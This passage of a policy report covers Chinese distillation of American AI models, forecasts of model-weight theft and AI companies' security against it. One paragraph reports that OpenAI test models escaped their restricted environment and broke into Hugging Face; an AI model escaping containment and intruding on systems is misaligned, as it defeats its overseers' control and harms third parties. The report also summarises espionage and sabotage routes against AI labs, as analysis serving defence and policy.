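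Chip controls only partly limit distillation, although Anthropic argues that doing it on a large scale requires advanced chips. The model being copied answers the questions on chips that belong to Anthropic or its cloud partners, and CNAS counts that as an advantage for China, because it frees Chinese chips for other work. Training a model on the answers also takes few chips. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so training a model of that kind on 300 billion tokens would take about 6.7 × 10^22 operations, less than 2 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for all of R1's training. The roughly 750 rented chips that the November 2026 rule allows could do it in about three days at 40 per cent of their top speed. Chip controls restrict the other stages of training much more.

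The American companies' bans explain much of the concealment. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI excludes China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, and Google permits use in Hong Kong and Singapore, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). A programmer in Shanghai who wants Claude's help with a spreadsheet has to evade the ban just as a distiller does. Many of the transfer stations' customers are probably people like this.

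Lifting the bans would not make distillation legitimate, because Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict using their models' answers to train competing models. Laboratories would still have a reason to hide, but more of them might use accounts that the companies could trace. In June 2026, OpenAI suspended Alibaba-affiliated users of its API, the service that connects its models to customers' software, because it suspected distillation.

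Government controls on models played almost no part in the campaigns described so far. The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came a week after the Alibaba campaign ended.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Companies with unrestricted access to chips distil too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model. Moonshot publishes its weights, so this was legal. Lambert's institute used donated computing credits to produce training data for Olmo 3 because it didn't have enough chips or the money to buy more. A shortage of money, and not only of chips, can lead a laboratory to distil.

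The timing also suggests that the value of the models matters. The first chip controls date from October 2022, but the advisory traces the campaigns only to late 2024, when models that reason step by step had just appeared. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, although no export rule had changed that day. However, a chip shortage may take years to have an effect, so the delay doesn't rule out the controls as a cause.

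Monthly records of suspected distillation for each laboratory would be the most useful evidence. If scarce chips drive distillation, the volume should have risen between April and July 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, and fallen afterwards. Laboratories with good access to chips abroad should also distil less, relative to their size, than other laboratories. If competition drives distillation, the volume should rise and fall with the release of better models, and small laboratories in countries without chip restrictions should show much the same pattern. To measure the effect of the companies' bans, researchers could compare how often people use false accounts to reach Claude and to reach Gemini, which is sold in more places.

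Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold most of these records, but they see only part of the traffic because some requests go through cloud companies or services that spread questions across several models. The published totals don't show a reliable trend either. Alibaba's campaign was larger than the three earlier ones combined, but Anthropic had improved its detection by then.

### A standard technique with an uncertain legal status

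AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and OpenAI sells tools that let its customers do the same. The three agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to its scale and to the evasion. CyberScoop notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who accuse them of training on protected work without permission.

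Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. Lohn told the congressional commission that it was uncertain whether the laws on computer fraud, digital copyright or economic espionage prohibit unauthorised, or "adversarial", distillation. The methods used to gain access are easier to prosecute. CNAS thinks that using false credentials may be wire fraud and unauthorised access to a computer, and that selling them may be a crime in many countries.

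It is also unclear whether export law covers querying a model over the internet. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model this way does not export it, but the department had just taken the opposite view in its June directive. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in April, would direct the government to identify companies that run campaigns to copy models through their answers and would authorise sanctions against them.

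American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no specific commitments. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation for use in industry but don't tell companies to distil American models. Some Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

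### How much of the gap it explains

The same American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and described it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

CNAS argues that distillation must be benefiting these companies, because otherwise they would be making a remarkable strategic error. That shows distillation is worth its price, but even a modest benefit would justify the expense, because transfer stations sell access for a fraction of the official rate.

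In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, the AI researcher Beren (2026) thinks that distillation, or training a student model on the answers of the best models, gives the student a very good start in reasoning, but that Chinese laboratories would not slow down much without it. Lambert also does not consider distillation crucial to their results. Epoch AI finds it the most convincing explanation of how laboratories with few chips could keep up, but not enough to close a tenfold gap.

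Directly testing how much copying helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied answers and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody outside the laboratories has the model or the data. Test scores can't settle the question because they have more than one plausible explanation. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which are probably easy to copy, but Chinese companies may also have put most of their effort into those subjects because they are profitable.

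### Defences and their cost

Anthropic has built classifiers to detect distillation and attempts to draw out hidden reasoning, and tools to detect coordinated accounts. It has also tightened identity checks for students, teachers, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers most often posed as one of these. The advisory recommends watching for new accounts that reach their maximum use immediately and subscriptions with unusually heavy use.

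Every such check flags some honest customers. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector finds 90 per cent of the distillers but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 22,500 distillers and nearly 100,000 honest customers, so about four out of five flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. These numbers are invented, but any detector has this problem when its targets are rare.

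Such errors matter more if the company acts in secret. The agencies recommend giving suspected distillers subtly different answers, for example with shallower reasoning, without telling them. They want companies to inform legitimate researchers of such changes, but a company first has to know who those researchers are. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. Lohn says the Claude Code source that leaked in March contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy Anthropic's product.

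Even without mistakes, hiding a model's reasoning prevents customers from checking how it reached an answer. Google's Gemini once displayed its reasoning, which researchers used in early studies. Google later hid it, probably because it feared distillation.

Sharing information between companies would help most against campaigns that spread their questions widely. The obstacle is partly legal, since CNAS says companies are unsure whether sharing would violate competition law or the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of customers' messages and records. Amazon's cloud service also promises not to share customers' questions and answers with the companies whose models it offers. CNAS suggests exchanging hashes, short codes calculated from suspicious questions, which would reveal a match without revealing the text.

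There is little evidence on how well these defences work. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but Anthropic's disclosure gives neither a detection rate nor an estimate of how much worse the student model was as a result. Anthropic described its defences in February, and the Alibaba campaign began two months later. One transfer station lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary business expenses, which suggests that closing accounts raises the price of access without cutting it off. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*, researchers in China have also worked on making distillation harder to detect.

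Better defences against distillation would not necessarily push laboratories towards stealing weights. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that strong open-weight models can serve as teachers instead, and may be easier to distil from. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, and would affect independent laboratories more than large companies with plenty of their own data.

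## Forecasts and scenarios of model theft

Most forecasts of AI theft are about weights and research methods rather than distillation. They can include three separate claims: that someone will attempt a theft, that the attempt will succeed, and that export controls will be the reason. Forecasters often merge the first two and say little about the third.

### Aschenbrenner's warning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early prediction in June 2024. In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote, without giving a probability, that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. By breakthroughs he meant the methods needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

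Aschenbrenner worried less about the theft of GPT-4's weights, because he thought they would do little for China without the methods used to train the model. Better methods let a laboratory get the same results from fewer chips, and he estimated that stealing them could be worth as much as having a computing cluster ten times as large. He expected weights to be a greater concern later, and cited an unnamed security expert who thought that if China made stealing an AGI's weights its top priority, it could probably succeed despite a private company's best efforts. The expert thought that only something like a government project could bring the probability below 10 per cent.

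The 24 months ended in June 2026, and nobody has publicly shown that a breakthrough reached China through espionage in that time. Linwei Ding's thefts from Google took place before the essay appeared. But the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek quickly matched the main advance of the period, models that reason step by step. According to a note in AI 2027, a scenario discussed below, DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025 and was competitive with OpenAI's o1, released a month earlier, although OpenAI had probably had a similar model internally for longer. DeepSeek could have got there through its own research, distillation or stolen methods, and the public record does not rule out theft.

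Commenters on *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) disagreed about what to infer from the lack of any known state theft of model weights or methods. One counted it against Aschenbrenner's picture of an arms race. Another doubted that we should expect enough evidence of espionage to have emerged by now. The second view is more convincing for methods, because an employee can pass them on in conversation without copying a file.

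### The theft in AI 2027

AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, contains the most detailed public forecast of model theft. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By mid-2026, chip controls and a lack of state support have left China with about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. Beijing starts to merge its AI laboratories into a national project. Its intelligence services, which already collect OpenBrain's research secrets, now plan to steal the company's model weights. They expect only one chance, so they must decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one that OpenBrain may protect more carefully.

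By January 2027, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2, which triples the speed of the company's research on algorithms and is nearly as good at hacking as the best humans. The company keeps the model for internal use. In February, China's leaders order its theft, and the attackers use an insider's access to copy the weights in under two hours. OpenBrain's monitoring detects the transfer too late. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it started too late.

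Kokotajlo and his co-authors called the scenario their best guess but gave no probability for the theft. The February 2027 date was not firm either, because 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI but their median estimates were later. In July 2025 they moved their median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers a year and a half later. Two of the scenario's authors returned to earlier dates in the first quarter of 2026, according to FutureSearch, whose forecasters had studied the original model and expected slower progress.

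*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, explains why the theft succeeds. Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, adapts the five security levels of the research organisation RAND. A company reaches a level if it has a 95 per cent chance of defeating a two-month attempt to steal its weights by the class of attacker assigned to that level. He expected the leading American company to be at level 2, which protects against individual professional hackers, until 2026. It would reach level 3, which covers criminal syndicates and insiders, by December 2026, and level 4, which covers ordinary operations by intelligence services, only in August 2027. In February 2027, Chinese intelligence would therefore face defences built for a weaker attacker.

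Dean also assumed that some employees were already leaking secrets. Among those with privileged access, he estimated 5 leakers out of about 1,000 at the end of 2024, 10 out of 1,500 at the end of 2025 and 20 out of 2,000 at the end of 2026. He based the starting rate roughly on the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. No public case confirms these numbers, but Dean was estimating uncaught spies.

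Several of the scenario's background assumptions can be checked:

| Assumption for 2026 | Public record |
|---|---|
| Smugglers bring chips equal to 450,000 H100s into China between mid-2025 and mid-2026 | Epoch AI's central estimate for the calendar year 2025 is 480,000 |
| China's best laboratory is about six months behind | DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind in April |
| China begins to merge its AI laboratories in mid-2026 | American agencies still described six separate companies in September |
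| Intelligence services plan to steal weights in mid-2026 | Secrecy prevents a verdict |

DeepSeek's estimate comes from Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, while Just Security puts the average gap between Chinese and American models at about seven months. The merger was always the least expected part of the AI 2027 scenario. In March 2026, users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave China a 9 per cent chance of nationalising AI research by the end of the year (*Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*). The scenario was right about the chip shortage and the size of the gap, but both could continue for years without a theft.

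### Espionage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage for a different reason. A country that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all others, and one that lost control of it could endanger everyone, so rivals would disable such a project before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

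Hendrycks and colleagues list the actions a country could take against an AI project in order of escalation. The country first spies on the company's messages, devices and buildings to learn how far the project has advanced and where it is vulnerable. The next step includes stealing model weights and secretly degrading training runs. Open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants follow, then physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities. They want governments to make these steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes sabotage of an AI project for the start of a larger war.

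Stealing weights does not fit well on this ladder. Unlike degrading a training run, which slows the rival, theft helps the thief catch up but leaves the rival's project running. It could end one country's monopoly, but it would also give a second government a dangerous model.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that AI companies could stop the most capable states from stealing model weights. Doing so could take years and would exclude many of the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. They instead recommend protecting weights against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. They think a public release of weights that could help terrorists build biological weapons may be far worse than theft by a rival superpower.

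They give no date or probability, and their theory is hard to test. Training runs sometimes go badly without any interference, which they consider useful cover for a saboteur. A company whose new model performed badly might never learn whether an intelligence service was responsible.

### Polls, markets and exercises

Dean's supplement also reports two polls of people who attended AI security workshops. In Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed. Someone who thought the chance of theft was 55 per cent could have agreed, so the 78 per cent who agreed did not necessarily see a 78 per cent chance of theft. Workshop attendees are also probably more worried than other security specialists.

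In January 2025, a group of ten estimated a 46.9 per cent chance that, if a state stole model weights in 2027, the American government would discover the theft within a month. Dean raised the figure for the scenario, in which the White House learns of the theft immediately. If the group was right, the scenario could come true in February 2027 without any news of a theft that month.

Prediction markets depend even more on disclosure. In May 2026, 36 participants on Manifold gave a 41 per cent chance that a leading AI company would report before 2027 that hackers had stolen its weights. The answer is yes only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses the attack and believes that the intruders took proprietary weights. If only half of such thefts were announced in time, 41 per cent would imply about an 82 per cent chance of a theft, which looks far too high. Two participants who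 explained their bets put the chance of an announcement at about 25 and 18 per cent. No company had announced such a theft by early December, so the answer will probably be no.

Metaculus forecasters have estimated the chance that someone will steal or leak the weights of any AI system from a frontier laboratory before 2030, a question with a later deadline and a looser condition. The estimate was 57 per cent in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, from only six forecasters, and later rose to 68 per cent in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. Another accident like Meta's LLaMA leak would be enough for a "yes", even if no spying were involved. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* before 2030 stands at 50 per cent, but with only three participants it is very weak evidence.

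Some forecasters now consider theft by an AI model. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Fourteen forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7 per cent chance of confirmation before 2027 that the models took any of OpenAI's weights (*Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…*). Such a theft would not require a foreign government or a shortage of chips.

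The boldest current forecast, in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading laboratory within a year. The report gives no probability. Of the 69 earlier predictions it has graded since 2018, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. Only two of the ten from 2025 came true. The graded predictions cover subjects as varied as video games and company takeovers, so they are a poor guide to the odds of a theft.

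The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a larger survey, which ran from 30 April 2026 until just before the Hugging Face incident. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the experts thought basic security failures were likely to be the biggest cause of problems such as stolen weights. If they are right, an attacker may not need an operation as elaborate as the one in AI 2027.

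The scenario also has an accompanying tabletop exercise, in which participants play governments and companies. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part, as have congressional staff. The exercise begins in April 2027, after China has stolen the weights of a model that programs better than any human. The organisers chose this starting point partly because they think it unlikely that any company's security will soon be good enough to stop China. The exercise can show how people might respond to a theft, but not how likely a theft is.

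### The role of export controls

None of these forecasts estimates how much export controls would add to the risk. Aschenbrenner thought the controls perhaps tripled Chinese laboratories' computing costs, and complained that leaked methods were giving the laboratories back an equal advantage. In his account, leaks offset the controls but are not a response to them. He expected espionage to increase once Beijing understood what AGI could do. Hendrycks and colleagues base their prediction on fear of a rival's monopoly, and China would have reason to fear that even if it could buy every chip it wanted.

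AI 2027 comes closest to the claim that controls cause theft, because chip controls contribute to the shortage that keeps DeepCent behind. But China orders the theft only when Agent-2 appears, and no export rule would have let it buy access to Agent-2, because OpenBrain had not released the model. With more chips, DeepCent might have had a comparable model of its own and less need to steal, but it would also have had more capacity to run a stolen one. The scenario has no version without chip controls, so it cannot show which effect would be larger.

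A hypothetical example shows how much the three claims differ. If there is a 90 per cent chance that China tries to steal a certain model, and a 50 per cent chance that it succeeds if it tries, the chance of a theft is 45 per cent. If one in five such thefts would not have happened without export controls, the chance of a theft caused by the controls is 9 per cent. The workshop poll and the prediction markets estimate the chance of a theft, or of a theft that becomes public, but not the chance of a theft caused by the controls.

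### If open models follow within months

Some observers expect theft to matter little. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), written with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude, says Aschenbrenner was wrong to expect open models to fade. It puts the best open models three to six months behind the leading closed ones and argues that locking up weights therefore "buys time, not denial". Its author would reconsider if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two model generations in a row.

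A commenter objected that open models were still far behind closed ones, which investors were clearly betting on. The author replied that investors may be paying for a temporary lead. The comparison of open and closed models also leaves out internal models, which The Cipher Brief describes as an especially tempting target for China.

How much a few months' delay matters depends on how much the model speeds up research. In AI 2027, if a rival waited six months for a free equivalent of Agent-2, OpenBrain would meanwhile make as much progress on algorithms as human researchers would normally make in eighteen months. If the best internal model made research only a tenth faster, OpenBrain would make less than seven months' worth of progress in that time, and the rival would gain little by risking a theft.

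## How well AI companies are protected against theft

Forecasts of model theft depend heavily on how good the companies' defences are. For AI 2027, Dean adapted the five-level scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). He expected the leading American company to reach level 3 by December 2026. On 4 December the *Financial Times* reported security assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or slightly below.

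### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND concentrates on weights partly because it considers them easier to guard than other parts of a model. The weights take up a very large file, and most people who work with a model never have to read it, so a company can keep the weights behind an interface that makes copying difficult. The architecture is much smaller, and many more employees need to know it. But a company can't simply disconnect the machines that hold a commercial model's weights, because customers expect the model to be online at all times.

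The study lists 38 ways to get at the weights, in nine groups. They include stealing passwords, exploiting software flaws, breaking into a building, tampering with a supplier's products, bribing staff and, at the most extreme, a military takeover. RAND included a method if it found evidence of a real attack that had used it, if most experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

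The study also sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level should stop the corresponding class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
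| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company at level 3 should usually stop a gang with a million dollars to spend, but an intelligence service that wants a model worth billions could spend far more.

RAND asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method of attack. According to its announcement of the study (RAND (2024)), the experts gave an amateur less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software on which a model runs, and the most capable states more than 80 per cent.

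These figures describe single routes, and a theft may need several steps. An attacker who must complete three independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, has only a 51 per cent chance of completing all three. But an attacker can also try many routes. If 38 independent routes each offered a 2 per cent chance of success, trying them all would give about a 54 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A company therefore gains little from securing one route well if it neglects the others.

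### How far to trust the estimates

The scores are averages of expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so earlier, and the rest came from government, the security industry and research on insiders. The experts gave estimates, commented on draft scores and discussed them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought wrong. A score that nobody disputed may therefore rest on very few opinions.

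Such estimates are useful for ranking dangers, since hardly anyone doubts that a leading state can do far more than an amateur. They are much less reliable as probabilities, because nobody has a record of attempts to check them against. Tests can't fully replace that record, because the testers an AI company hires to imitate a Chinese intelligence service won't have a billion dollars and several years to spend on an attack.

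The estimates are also more than two years old. AI models can now carry out long attacks on weakly defended networks without human help, so a hobbyist may be able to do things that RAND's experts expected only of professionals. A company that met level 3 in 2024 may no longer meet it, even if its defenses are the same. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses in their systems, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders have gained more.

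### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

Outsiders have had to rely on informed guesses for most of the time since RAND published its scale. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and approaching level 3. She thought a few might have begun on level 4 and some were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no company publishes its level. Thiergart co-leads a group of about forty people from across the industry who want to make level 5 possible for American laboratories by about 2028.

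A month earlier, the consultancy Gladstone AI had warned that the leading AI data centres were vulnerable to theft and sabotage. According to TIME's *Exclusive Report*, Gladstone's researchers visited one data centre with former special forces soldiers who specialise in cyberespionage. They also heard of an attack on a top American technology company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. Neither the company nor the stolen material has been publicly identified, so the case adds little to the record of known thefts. Gladstone's warning about the data centres themselves is more useful, because companies may be unable to add strong physical protection after building them.

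The *Financial Times* reported more specific assessments but attributed them to two unnamed people. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, went slightly further under her own name. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, she said the two companies were "not even fully" at level 3 and well below what they would need against China.

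According to Gupta, Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods. Anthropic also did not think any leading developer had reached the necessary level. RAND's level 3 is supposed to cover insiders, so this admission is consistent with a rating slightly below 3. OpenAI has made no comparable admission, so there is less evidence about its security.

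Anthropic told the newspaper that protecting the most powerful models from states was a matter of national security and required companies and government to cooperate. According to the Greek news site Protothema, OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in its answer. The Israeli news site ynet points out that the report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

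Dean's forecast for December 2026 was therefore close, and perhaps slightly optimistic. But a low rating shows only that an attack by an intelligence service could work, not how many services have tried or whether export controls have made them more eager to try.

### Anthropic's security drive and its delay

Anthropic has disclosed more than its competitors about its efforts to improve security. In April 2026 its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. It had a model, Mythos, that well-resourced attackers would want, and its own staff were using far more autonomous AI agents than its monitoring could handle. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met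 the targets required to return to their previous work.

The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. These are sensible responses to RAND's 2024 advice, which included cutting the number of people with access and keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems. At the time, RAND found that companies had not widely adopted these measures but could do so within a year.

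On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would put off pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. He wanted the time to protect the weights better and to work on alignment, which means making a model act in line with human values and intentions. The delay is at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

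Mathur lists the accompanying measures in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and intends to move more of its research into similar environments. It is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which removes one way in for attackers. It has already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders.

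Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, Amodei writes that this number is typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry. Readers can't infer much about Anthropic's security from the total without knowing how serious the issues were. The number of remaining flaws matters more. If Anthropic's search caught 90 per cent of the flaws, about 2,000 would be left, and an intruder may need only a few. The repairs still help, because a foreign service searching with a comparable model would probably have found many of the same flaws.

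Anthropic has experimented with the more drastic protections that level 5 might require. It built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security to learn how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and examined which systems would take longest to adapt to having no outside connection. It focused less on the corresponding physical security. It plans to start running models in isolated environments soon.

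### What other companies have promised

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published a framework that calls for stronger security as models gain more dangerous abilities, but they use different terms. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly level 2 for a model that could give substantial help with major cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and level 4 for one that could replace a whole team of AI researchers. Google addresses these recommendations to the whole industry, arguing that one company's security achieves little if the others are careless.

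OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires security controls such as strict access management, layered defences and audits for models with "High" capability, for example in hacking. OpenAI promises to halt development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level until the company has worked out what adequate protection would be. Because OpenAI does not translate its controls into RAND levels, outsiders can't easily tell whether its standard is stricter than Google's.

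Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which it first applied in May 2025, aims to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. It does not cover states' most advanced operations or "sophisticated insiders". Defined broadly, that second group could include hundreds of people, some of them at other companies that handle the weights.

Anthropic has met, or is close to meeting, Google's condition for level 3 protection. METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to AI, WPXI reports. On Google's scale, such models need about the level of protection that Anthropic reportedly has or narrowly lacks. Models that could automate a whole research team would need level 4, and Anthropic doubts that any leading developer can yet resist state hackers.

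All three frameworks are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. The companies also judge their own compliance, although outside evaluators have recently gained more access.

### Knowledge in people's heads

Training methods are much harder to protect than the model weights file on the restricted clusters, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that extends the 2024 framework. The study defines algorithmic insights as new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Such an insight may exist in code, in a chat message, on a whiteboard and in the memory of everyone who attended the meeting. A thief may need only a few lines of code or a good explanation to steal it.

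The insights are valuable because they substitute for chips. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. A laboratory that stole a year of average progress could therefore do nearly three times as much with the same chips (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8). Aschenbrenner thought the theft of methods might bring a tenfold gain, which would equal about 27 months of progress at that rate.

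Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack routes for stealing the methods behind a company's models, compared with 38 for stealing weights, and define five further security levels for methods. To reach one of these levels, a company must first protect its weights to an appropriate level, since weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. The two levels can differ, so a company that thinks spies mainly want its weights might aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods.

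Better-funded attackers generally have a much better chance of stealing model weights. But the experts in the study thought that some methods of obtaining insights would work for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. These methods involve people and careless procedures more than hacking. For example, an employee might explain too much in a conference talk or to a friend at another company.

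The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing a project so that few people know all of it. Levels 1 and 2 mostly require good ordinary practice. At Level 3, companies also formally classify data, run a programme to detect insider threats, and divide their networks into separate parts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that companies could start on all of this now without becoming unrecognisable. Levels 4 and 5 could require shielded rooms that prevent electronic signals from leaking out, background checks to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

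Those restrictions would hinder a company more than equivalent protection for its weights, because they affect how everyone works. Researchers make progress partly by learning what colleagues have tried. If a company tells each team only what it needs to know, one team may repeat another's failed experiment, or solve another's problem without anyone noticing. Thiergart considers the strictest government practices unworkable for AI companies for this reason. She also thinks that American security clearances take too long and that the companies depend too heavily on foreign engineers to employ only American citizens.

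In early December, the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, although officials added that the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. An adversary that stole them could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. A mathematical method like this might fit in a short document, and a government that has spent years collecting encrypted messages would want it whether or not it could buy American chips.

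### What the law requires

American law still leaves AI companies largely free to decide how well to protect their weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure the weights of unreleased models against theft and tampering. A company that doesn't follow its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a company could comply by publishing a modest plan and carrying it out.

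New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with the fifteen days California generally allows. A short deadline helps only if the law counts the theft of weights as an incident, and California's law does so only if the theft results in death or injury. Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026 would close this gap by treating any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights, or malicious tampering with them, as a critical safety incident (Anthropic, 2026).

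The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the buildings and machines that house it. Companies may sign an accompanying code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing. They also promise to report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has refused.

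The code exempts models that are less capable than a model whose weights have been published, much as the abandoned Diffusion Rule did. But the methods used to develop an exempt model may still be worth stealing.

No federal law requires an AI company to protect its weights to a particular standard. Amodei wants Congress to make developers assess their security, alignment and monitoring before they train or internally deploy a new frontier model. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block training or release if the risks were too high. He wants states to remain free to set stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm if they fail to take reasonable care.

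Anthropic, which made these proposals, would have to follow the resulting law, as would its competitors. It may gain if the law requires what it already does. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, but it is a reason to examine how easily a company could satisfy them on paper. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports required risk assessments but worries that companies could write them to satisfy the regulator without changing much. The blog's example is Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy for its own decisions.

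### The case for a legal minimum

The misuse of a stolen model would mostly harm people outside the company, so even a well-run company will tend to spend less on security than would be best for everyone. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories could do much more and that the government should require it.

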